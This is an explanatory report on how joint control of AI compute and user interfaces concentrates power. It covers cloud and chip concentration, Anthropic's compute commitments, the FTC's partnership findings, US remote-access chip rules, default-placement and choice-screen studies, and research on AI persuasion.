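# Joint control of compute and user interfaces as a route to concentrated AI power

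## The layers of AI and who holds them

An actor has joint control of compute and user interfaces when it sets, through ownership or contract, the terms of access to both. Frontier compute is the chips, data centres and power that developers need to train and run the most capable AI models. The interface is the product or device feature through which people use AI, such as an assistant app, operating system, browser or messaging service. Google has large holdings in both. Other companies own one and rent or negotiate access to the other. Economists and lawyers disagree about how much power the combination gives over rivals, users and public institutions, and about whether competition law can restrain it, since most of that law long predates commercial AI.

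### From the phone to the chip

Suppose someone holds down a button on a phone and asks for a summary of a rental contract. The company that makes the phone's operating system has already chosen which assistant responds. Rival assistants may be a few taps away, but the user has to think of them, install them and open them, so being the default is a big advantage.

The assistant collects the question, the contract and perhaps some earlier conversation. A small model on the phone may be enough for simple tasks. For harder ones, the app sends everything over the internet to a large model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Its developer fixed those settings during training, a long and expensive computation over huge amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and each request uses computing capacity.

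The company that makes an app often did not build the model behind it. In that case, the app reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's service on terms the supplier sets. Those terms include price, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) lists several others, such as response speed, the number of requests the supplier will handle, the amount of text the model accepts at once, and which features or model versions a customer may use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell API access while running their own assistants, so some of their customers are also their competitors.

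The model runs in a data centre, a building full of servers with its own heavy supply of electricity and cooling. Some developers own data centres, but most rent capacity from cloud providers, companies that charge customers for the remote computing they use or reserve. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business, with 29%, 20% and 13% of worldwide cloud revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. Those shares cover all cloud computing, including payroll systems and video streaming as well as AI.

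The servers contain accelerators, chips that perform many calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, cites an estimate that Nvidia sells more than 80% of the GPUs used for AI. Google designs an alternative, the tensor processing unit or TPU, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips. Nearly all these companies depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. The chips work out the summary a fragment at a time, and it travels back through the data centre, the API and the app to the screen.

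Jackson and Hogg draw the supply chain as a line from chip production through data centres, cloud platforms and AI models to end users. That is sensible for a study of infrastructure, but it leaves out the interface, where a company can decide which model a user sees first. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for judging concentration across the whole system instead of by who owns the models. Counting models would overstate how much choice people have if competing models all run on the same cloud or reach users through the same platform.

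### Degrees of joint control

The simplest case is a company that owns every layer, and Google comes closest. It designs chips, runs data centres and a cloud business, trains the Gemini models, makes phones, and owns the Android operating system, the Chrome browser and the leading search engine. Google still buys chips from Nvidia and relies on factories like TSMC's to make its own, so no company owns the entire chain. But Google needs little permission from other companies between the data centre and the user's screen.

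Long contracts give a weaker and more conditional hold. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing shows how large these contracts have become. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the company's total commitments for computing and infrastructure at $542 billion or more. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, listed the minimum it owes the big cloud companies even if it leaves the capacity idle: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, compared with about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts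 $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

While a contract lasts, the tenant largely decides what the chips do. It can train a model on them, serve its own app or sell API access to others. The owner decides what happens at renewal, and an owner that competes with the tenant may want the chips for itself. Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud customer uses machines that the provider chooses and runs, whereas the tenant of an entire site has more say. OpenAI, for example, has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

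Even the companies thought to own AI compute increasingly share legal title to it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies, which separate the firms that use compute from the investors who own the buildings and machines. This is a good reason to define joint control by who sets the terms of access. A definition based on legal title would miss OpenAI's control, and in time it might miss part of Meta's.

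A minority stake, one too small to decide votes, ranks lower on the scale. Microsoft is among the largest investors in OpenAI, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in Anthropic. Such a stake may bring information and goodwill, but it does not by itself let the investor tell the developer whom to serve. It matters more when it comes with a supply contract. In November 2024 Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Jackson and Hogg describe this arrangement, in which the cloud company invests in the developer and the developer becomes its customer, as the typical form of partnership between the two.

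Companies that want to reach users through an interface they don't own usually do so through a default-placement deal, in which they pay the owner, or offer something else of value, to be the preset choice on the owner's devices. Evidence in the US government's case against Google showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Companies now make similar deals for AI. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would underlie Apple's own, including a new version of its assistant, Siri. Google reaches more users through these deals, but Apple still controls the device and can negotiate with another company when the term ends. A company that supplies a model under another company's brand also has less direct contact with users than the owner of an app does.

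### Who holds what in late 2026

The best public estimates of compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines company disclosures, analysts' figures and its own study of data centres. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that became a standard for training large models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to this unit using their peak speed at a common type of low-precision arithmetic. A chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak speed therefore counts as 2.3 H100s, though real performance varies with the task.

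Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. By the same count, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures below for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used the same data. For companies that mostly rent compute, the relevant figure is how much they use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for five developers.

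Figures for reach are harder to compare because companies measure it differently. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported more than a billion monthly users of the Gemini app in October. The other companies publish counts of devices, accounts or daily visitors, some from 2025. For Claude, the most useful figure is a forecast by the research firm Emarketer, reported in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, that 5.4% of American internet users will use it in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

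| Company | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main interfaces and their reach | Ends held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns about 5 million; its lab, Google DeepMind, uses about 1.6 million | Gemini app, over 1 billion monthly users; also Android, Chrome and Search | Both, by ownership |
| Microsoft | Owns just under 3.5 million | Windows, over 1 billion devices (2025); also Office and the Edge browser | Both, by ownership |
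| Amazon | Owns about 2.5 million | Alexa, about 600 million devices (2025); also its shop | Both, by ownership; weaker at the interface |
| Meta | Owns about 2.25 million; its lab uses about 1 million | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, about 3.5 billion people a day (late 2025) | Both, by ownership |
| Apple | Not among the large owners that Epoch AI tracks | iPhones and other devices, over 2.5 billion in use (January 2026) | Interface only |
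| OpenAI | Uses about 1.7 million, nearly all rented | ChatGPT and other products, 1.2 billion weekly users | Both: interface owned, compute by contract |
| Anthropic | Uses about 1.2 million, nearly all rented | Claude, a forecast 5.4% of US internet users in 2026 | Compute only, by contract |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Uses about 0.6 million, mostly its own | X and Grok, about 600 million monthly users (January 2026) | Both, by ownership, on a smaller scale |
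| Tencent | All Chinese companies together own about 1 million | WeChat, about 1.4 billion monthly accounts (2025) | Both, mainly within China |

The compute column is already out of date, though the overall picture probably hasn't changed. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a company that kept pace would now hold about three times the amount shown. The largest owners are investing heavily to keep up. As of July 2026, Amazon expected capital spending of $220 billion for the year, Google $195–205 billion and Meta $130–145 billion, with Microsoft between Meta and Google, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon's total includes warehouses as well as data centres, but the order below Google may well have changed.

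Companies don't use all the compute they own for frontier AI, and the gap is widest at Google. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of the rest runs search and advertising. That left Google DeepMind with about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap almost entirely. Because Google owns its compute, it can move capacity from outside customers to its own models as contracts allow, whereas OpenAI has no such reserve.

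Some entries marked "both" need qualifying. Meta's messaging services reach more people than any assistant, but in early 2026 Meta had no cloud business, so its leverage over rival developers came from control of access to users rather than supply of compute. Microsoft is strong on office computers but has no phone platform, and Amazon's interfaces are mainly in homes and shopping. xAI has all the layers on a small scale, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI is the hardest to place. It sets the terms for hundreds of millions of people and for the developers who use its API, but it reaches most phones through Apple's and Google's operating systems and runs on other companies' machines. Its joint control therefore depends on those companies keeping to their agreements.

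Apple and Anthropic each hold only one end of the AI stack. Apple can choose among model suppliers because it has the users, and Anthropic can sell to businesses and programmers without a large consumer audience. Each has to bargain with companies that own what it lacks, and several of those companies compete with it.

### The legal terms

Courts and regulators applying competition law usually begin by defining a relevant market, meaning the products and geographical area among which customers would switch if one supplier raised its price or lowered its quality. The definition can decide a case. ChatGPT, for example, has a much larger share of a market for AI assistants than of one that also includes search engines. Courts and regulators then ask whether a company has market power, meaning that it can profitably raise prices or lower quality because customers lack good alternatives. American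 law calls a high and lasting degree of market power monopoly power. The similar European concept is dominance, which means freedom to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals, but not to win one with a better product. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. Merger control allows authorities to act earlier, by blocking a purchase or attaching conditions to it before the companies combine. However, Jackson and Hogg warn that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers may fall below the thresholds for review.

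The table's figures are not market shares in this legal sense, but they suggest that Section 2 and Article 102 could be hard to apply to compute. European courts presume dominance at a share of about 50%, and American courts usually require a higher share to infer monopoly power. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has about a quarter of the world's supply. To use either law against Google's position in compute, a regulator would have to define a narrower market or rely on evidence other than share. Ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply in advance, avoids some of this work. The main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places standing duties on companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers because businesses depend on them to reach users. The Commission need not first prove dominance or abuse.

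## Control of compute

Google's quarter of the world's AI compute would probably not make it legally dominant, but a supplier can have great power over one customer without a large share of the total. If a developer needs 50,000 accelerators by March and only one supplier has any left, that supplier can largely set the terms.

### What a supplier can do

A compute supplier can refuse to serve a developer, but a supplier that can't meet demand is more likely to ration, deciding who gets new chips first. Chip designers release a new generation every year or two, so a developer that has to wait trains on older hardware while its rivals move to newer chips. Jackson and Hogg warn that in a shortage, cloud companies and chip makers may put their own projects and favoured partners first.

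Scarcity also affects the price of chips. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) puts the cost of an Nvidia H100 at up to $40,000, compared with $10,000 for a chip from two generations earlier. Much of the increase pays for a faster chip, but Nvidia's gross margin of more than 70% suggests that buyers had few good alternatives.

A supplier may want something besides money, such as shares in the customer or a promise to buy from nobody else. It also learns about the customer's plans. A developer has to tell its supplier how many chips it will need, where and when, and from this the supplier can estimate the size and date of the developer's next model and how quickly its product is growing. The supplier can also cut the customer off, most easily by declining to renew. Doing so mid-contract would normally invite a lawsuit, but damages paid two years later wouldn't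 bring back the users the developer had lost in the meantime.

### Training and inference

How much losing compute harms a developer depends on what the compute is for. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Losing them delays the developer's next model, but its existing products keep working. Inference needs capacity constantly, and the need grows with each new user. A developer that loses this capacity must almost immediately slow its answers, limit how much people can use the product or turn customers away. Developers therefore become more dependent on whoever supplies the chips as their products succeed.

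Inference is easier to move than training, however. A developer can run copies of a finished model at many sites, with several suppliers and on a wider range of chips. Meyers and Bourreau cite a forecast by the bank Barclays that Nvidia will supply nearly all the chips for frontier training but only about half of those for inference. Smaller cloud companies that can't afford a training cluster can often still run models for customers. Publicly funded supercomputers are useful mainly for training, because users get time on them for limited periods and a commercial service has to run continuously.

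A supplier of training compute can sometimes keep the inference business too. Meyers and Bourreau note that when a developer adapts a model with a cloud company's proprietary tools, it may receive only the model's outputs, not the adapted model itself. The developer then can't take the model to a cheaper supplier.

### Where supply is concentrated

Jackson and Hogg list six parts of the supply chain with very few suppliers. In three of them, a single company (Nvidia, TSMC, or ASML) reportedly has more than 80% of world supply. ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The top three companies together have more than 60% in each of the other three parts, which are cloud computing, chip-design software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an accelerator. Jackson and Hogg did not define these segments as markets in the legal sense, and they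 point out that a high share can be the reward for a successful invention.

Meyers and Bourreau estimate that the three largest providers have about 75% of public cloud computing but almost all new AI projects in the public cloud, so their overall cloud share may understate concentration in AI. New suppliers face high costs and long waits. A single chip-making tool can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a data centre can take years to build and connect to the grid. Slow planning and grid connections hold back the whole industry, but they favour companies that already have buildings with power.

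Customers also face obstacles to leaving a supplier. Large buyers often commit to minimum volumes for several years. Some cloud companies charge for moving data out, although the EU's Data Act requires them to drop these charges by January 2027 for customers who are switching providers. Much AI software also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so developers who move to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest their code. None of this is necessarily illegal. Several authorities had opened investigations into AI chip designers by late 2025, but Jackson and Hogg found no completed enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure.

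### What the partnership contracts contained

The best evidence of how suppliers use their position comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic's publicly reported commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google.

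This arrangement limits the investor's risk. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that it could resell the hardware or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Microsoft's profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion, and Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The cloud companies' influence came mostly through other contract terms. At least one agreement gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before it was available on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for its direct customers. That clause concerns access to users as much as compute, and a developer would be unlikely to accept it from a supplier it could easily replace.

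The cloud companies also learned a lot from these partnerships. One received customer counts and weekly revenue trends for its partner's API. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A document described one partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model could compete. One company valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Such information would be useful to an ordinary supplier, but it is far more valuable to one that is also building a rival model.

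In return, the developers received benefits including discounts larger than some that the cloud companies advertised, engineering help and a route to business customers. Companies outside the partnerships were the clearest losers. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. Other developers reported waiting months to rent accelerators. The staff did not know whether access had improved by 2025.

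The published report omits many names and figures, so it is often unclear which partnership a contract term belongs to. The staff collected documents only from the five companies and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners supported the release only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The report is therefore good evidence of what suppliers asked for but much weaker evidence of harm to competition.

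At least one of the strictest terms also proved negotiable. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and confirmed this in 2023, yet by early 2025 it had also made deals with Oracle and with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Meyers and Bourreau take this as a sign that developers keep considerable freedom. But it may mainly reflect OpenAI's importance to Microsoft, since a developer with fewer users would have had less to bargain with.

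### The size of the commitments in 2026

The sums have grown greatly since the FTC study. Anthropic's stock-market filing in early November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $213.8 billion of that is conditional or can be terminated. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year from the end of September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so about half is due after that.

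Contracts like these protect a developer from being turned away and prevent others from using the capacity it has reserved. But the developer has to pay for most of that capacity even if demand is lower than expected. If the developer struggles to make its minimum payments, the supplier is in a strong position to ask for other concessions. Forlini reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which would reduce its dependence on landlords but not on chip makers.

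Long commitments suggest that companies expect compute to be scarce, since few would bind themselves until 2045 if they expected to be able to rent it at short notice. They don't prove that it is scarce, because companies may also sign them out of optimism or because a competitor has.

### A cut-off by law

Private suppliers rarely cut off a large developer, so there are few cases to learn from. A close equivalent is the American government's restriction of advanced chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. In guidance of 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply such chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned in a third country.

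A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic uses. Linked data centres count as one. The rule still seems to allow these companies to rent small amounts of compute at several unconnected sites, which would help with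 inference much more than with training.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. That month, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of copying an Anthropic model's abilities by training on its outputs. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

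If that is right, losing nearly all foreign compute would halve Moonshot's pace without putting it out of business. That is a serious handicap when leading models go out of date within months. But the figure is a forecast relayed by unnamed sources. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the full effect can't have appeared yet. American companies are also trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, so if Moonshot does slow down, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

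The comparison with a private refusal is also imperfect. A government can close off many suppliers at once, whereas a developer that loses one cloud company can try another. But Moonshot can turn to suppliers in its home market, where Huawei had an estimated 28% of AI accelerator sales in 2025, according to Jackson and Hogg. A start-up elsewhere might do worse than Moonshot if the one American cloud company it relied on refused to serve it while the others had no spare capacity.

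### The case that compute is not a bottleneck

Meyers and Bourreau make the fullest argument that developers have enough choice. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, although the views are the authors' own.

AI developers can get compute from several kinds of supplier. They can buy chips, put them in a shared data centre, or rent from a general cloud company such as Oracle or a specialist such as CoreWeave or Nebius. In a table based on work by the UK's competition authority, eight of 13 developers used more than one cloud company. Two of the other five used only Oracle or only CoreWeave. Several developers bought from companies whose models competed with their own, as Anthropic did from Google. Nvidia has an interest in keeping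 the cloud market competitive, and has invested in smaller cloud companies and given some of them early access to new chips.

Meyers and Bourreau also see signs that the cloud companies' own chips are eroding Nvidia's lead and that demand is moving towards work that smaller suppliers can do. Developers increasingly adapt existing models instead of training new ones. They often start with open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a newcomer could get strong results at comparatively low cost. Open-weight models have since spread further, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes growing adoption of Chinese ones abroad.

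This is a good argument against the idea that one cloud company controls access to the compute AI needs. It is less convincing evidence that compute is easy to get, and conditions in 2026 have weakened it further. Multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once, can be a sign of healthy competition, but developers also do it when no single supplier has enough compute. Such a shortage may be why Anthropic has contracts with the three biggest cloud companies and SpaceX, and why even Google rents compute from SpaceX.

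Switching away from Nvidia or the large cloud companies can still leave a developer dependent on the same few companies. The cloud companies generally offer their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves Nvidia for Google's TPUs becomes more dependent on a competitor. TSMC makes most of these chips, as well as Nvidia's. The cloud provider CoreWeave relies on Nvidia for hardware and investment, and under an agreement that runs until 2032, Nvidia will buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

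Cheaper inference has not removed the need for more compute. Newer models often work through several lines of reasoning before they answer, and Meyers and Bourreau themselves observe that the cost of answering a request seems to be rising. An open-weight model saves its user most of the cost of training, but the user still needs chips to run it. Training the next model also requires chips, and if the American accusation is correct, Moonshot used restricted ones to train K3.

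Meyers and Bourreau call the strong position of the three big cloud companies a potential concern, and they accept that more choice for running models may not mean more choice for training them. That distinction has held up better than their overall optimism. A shortage can even help smaller suppliers for a while, since customers will try almost anyone with working chips, but it does little for a developer that needs a very large cluster soon.

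### When compute is hard to replace

Whether a supplier controls a developer's compute depends on what the developer could do if the supplier refused to serve it. The compute would be hard to replace if no other supplier could provide enough capacity before the developer fell badly behind. A developer training a frontier model would need a large linked cluster within perhaps a few months, while one running a popular assistant would need inference capacity within days, in places with fast connections to its users. Other suppliers are alternatives only if the developer's software can run on their chips without long delays and they are willing to sell. The largest ones have competing models and might have the same reasons to refuse.

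Building data centers would also have to be too slow, as it usually is for a company without a site that already has power. The developer's customers would also have to regard a smaller or older model as a poor substitute. If they were happy with an open-weight model that runs on modest hardware, losing access to frontier compute would matter much less.

A start-up that adapts open-weight models for law firms could probably switch to another cloud supplier within weeks, even when compute is scarce. OpenAI or Anthropic could move part of its work but would struggle to replace a major supplier within a year. Their size gives them some protection, because a cloud company that dropped either of them would lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Mid-sized developers are probably the most exposed, because they need a large cluster to compete at the frontier but don't yet buy enough for any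 supplier to mind losing them.

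## Control of the interface

A developer with all the chips it needs still has to reach people, usually through a phone, browser or messaging service that another company runs. That company chooses the default assistant and decides what an assistant can access on the device, such as the page on the screen or the owner's calendar, and what it can do in other apps, such as sending a message or ordering a taxi. Whoever runs the assistant decides which answers, products and sources come first.

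Control of an interface gives its holder three kinds of power. The holder controls access by deciding which companies reach users and on what terms. It influences attention and belief by choosing what users see and what the assistant tells them. It can also observe people as they use the product and learn about them. One company doesn't always have all three powers. Apple, for example, decides what ChatGPT can do on an iPhone, but OpenAI writes ChatGPT's instructions and stores the conversations.

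### Defaults and choice screens

A company that controls an interface can shut rivals out entirely, as Meta did when it barred rival assistants from WhatsApp. It can also reserve useful device features for its own assistant, a practice that led the EU to order Google in 2026 to open parts of Android. Setting a default is milder, because users can change it. Most economic research on how often they do so covers web search, where default placement was central to the US government's case against Google.

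*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches until two months after the first survey. The researchers left one group alone and randomly assigned everyone else to one of three treatments. People in the active-choice group had to pick a default search engine and got help setting it. Those in the default-change group could earn $10 by switching for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. The last group could earn a bonus, usually $10, by switching for two weeks, after which they had to choose again.

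Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, with only 1.2% of Google users picking Microsoft's Bing. Liking Google does not seem to fully explain this, because 58% of Google users accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of them kept using it afterwards. Their ratings of Bing's quality had risen by a sizeable 0.6 standard deviations. In the default-change group, 81% of Google users accepted the payment, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered to.

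Google's default therefore seems to protect it mainly by keeping people from trying the alternative. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of changing the setting hardly matters, but that about a third of users don't pay enough attention to switch even when they would prefer to. They used these estimates to simulate several changes to the American desktop market, where Bing starts with an 11% share.

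| Simulated change | Bing's market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Up 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Users pay full attention, switch at no cost and know both products' quality | Up 13 points | Gain of $6 a person each year |
| Bing is the default in every browser, with a choice screen later | Up 15 points | Almost none |
| Bing is the default in every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 a person each year |

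Making Bing the default everywhere shifts the market most, but it harms many people who strongly prefer Google and would fail to switch back. Letting people try Bing before they choose avoids most of that harm.

The participants were better educated and richer than Americans in general. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. The experiment also didn't cover phones, where changing a default may be harder. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) designed an experiment to fill this gap by changing search defaults on iPhones, but they were still collecting data when they described it in *Competition by Design*.

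Choice screens and other changes to defaults have had uneven effects in practice. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that these remedies cut Google's search share by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the gap to differences in the local markets and in the remedies, including how many users each remedy reached. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, says others have misread this research as proof that a choice screen can significantly shrink a dominant company's share.

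From March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple and Google to show European phone users a choice of browsers. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would have been without the choice screens, but only 12% higher on Android.

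Apple and Google carried out the same duty differently. Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari, and later showed it again to those who still had Safari as their default. Google showed one mainly on new or reset Android devices, and Chrome usually stayed at the bottom of the home screen even if the user picked another browser. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimated that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen.

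Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and their data don't cover other browsers. Doubling the use of a small browser may take very little from Safari or Chrome, so this is compatible with the tiny European effect that Decarolis and colleagues found in search. The result suggests that a choice screen can matter a lot to a small rival. But the company whose default is being challenged usually designs the screen, and details such as who sees it and when can decide whether it works.

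### ChatGPT and Copilot

Microsoft's control over defaults has not made it the leader in AI assistants, and ChatGPT built its huge audience without an operating system of its own. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that, of 840 surveyed Americans who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot.

Microsoft put Copilot throughout Windows and Office, but fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers of its Microsoft 365 office subscription pay for it, according to *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026). Figures from the research firm Recon, summarised in Techmeme's *Recon*, suggest that the share of paying American users who named Copilot as their first choice fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% six months later. Part of Copilot's use comes from employers choosing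 it for their workers. Webster (2026), in *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*, reports that Copilot leads at work until workers can choose for themselves.

Copilot has done a little better since. *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, from eMarketer, describes YouGov surveys in which Copilot gained 3 points between February and July 2026 among all recent users of generative AI, including those who don't pay. But only 8.2% preferred it, compared with 33.7% for ChatGPT and 18.2% for Gemini.

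The search experiment helps to explain Copilot's weakness. Most Google users had never properly tried Bing, so the default kept them from finding out that they might like it. But many people had tried ChatGPT before Copilot appeared on their screens, so they could compare the two. A default is much less useful against a product that people already know and like.

Gemini is a better example of what distribution can do for a competitive product. Its share in the YouGov surveys rose by 6.8 points over the same five months, while ChatGPT's fell by 5.9. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini, although it still had more than a billion monthly users. Google places Gemini in products that people already use, but it also improved the models during this period, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.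 One assistant's growth also doesn't necessarily come at another's expense. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, which analysed app-store data on seven assistants from 2023 to 2025, found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category.

ChatGPT's success is strong evidence that a popular app can succeed even when a rival product is the default, but weaker evidence that an app can manage without the interface holder's cooperation. Apple and Google let ChatGPT into their app stores, and answering questions requires little more than a text box and an internet connection. But an assistant that reads the screen and operates other apps needs permissions that only the operating system can grant.

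### What users see and believe

People rarely leave a search engine because its results are somewhat worse ordered. Allcott and colleagues paid participants to use Bing and, for some of them, reversed the order of the ordinary search results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The true loss could have been as large as 9 points. Still, a company that moved its own products up the page, or a critical news story down, might not lose many users.

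Assistants can also persuade people through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

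Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations containing more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. However, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

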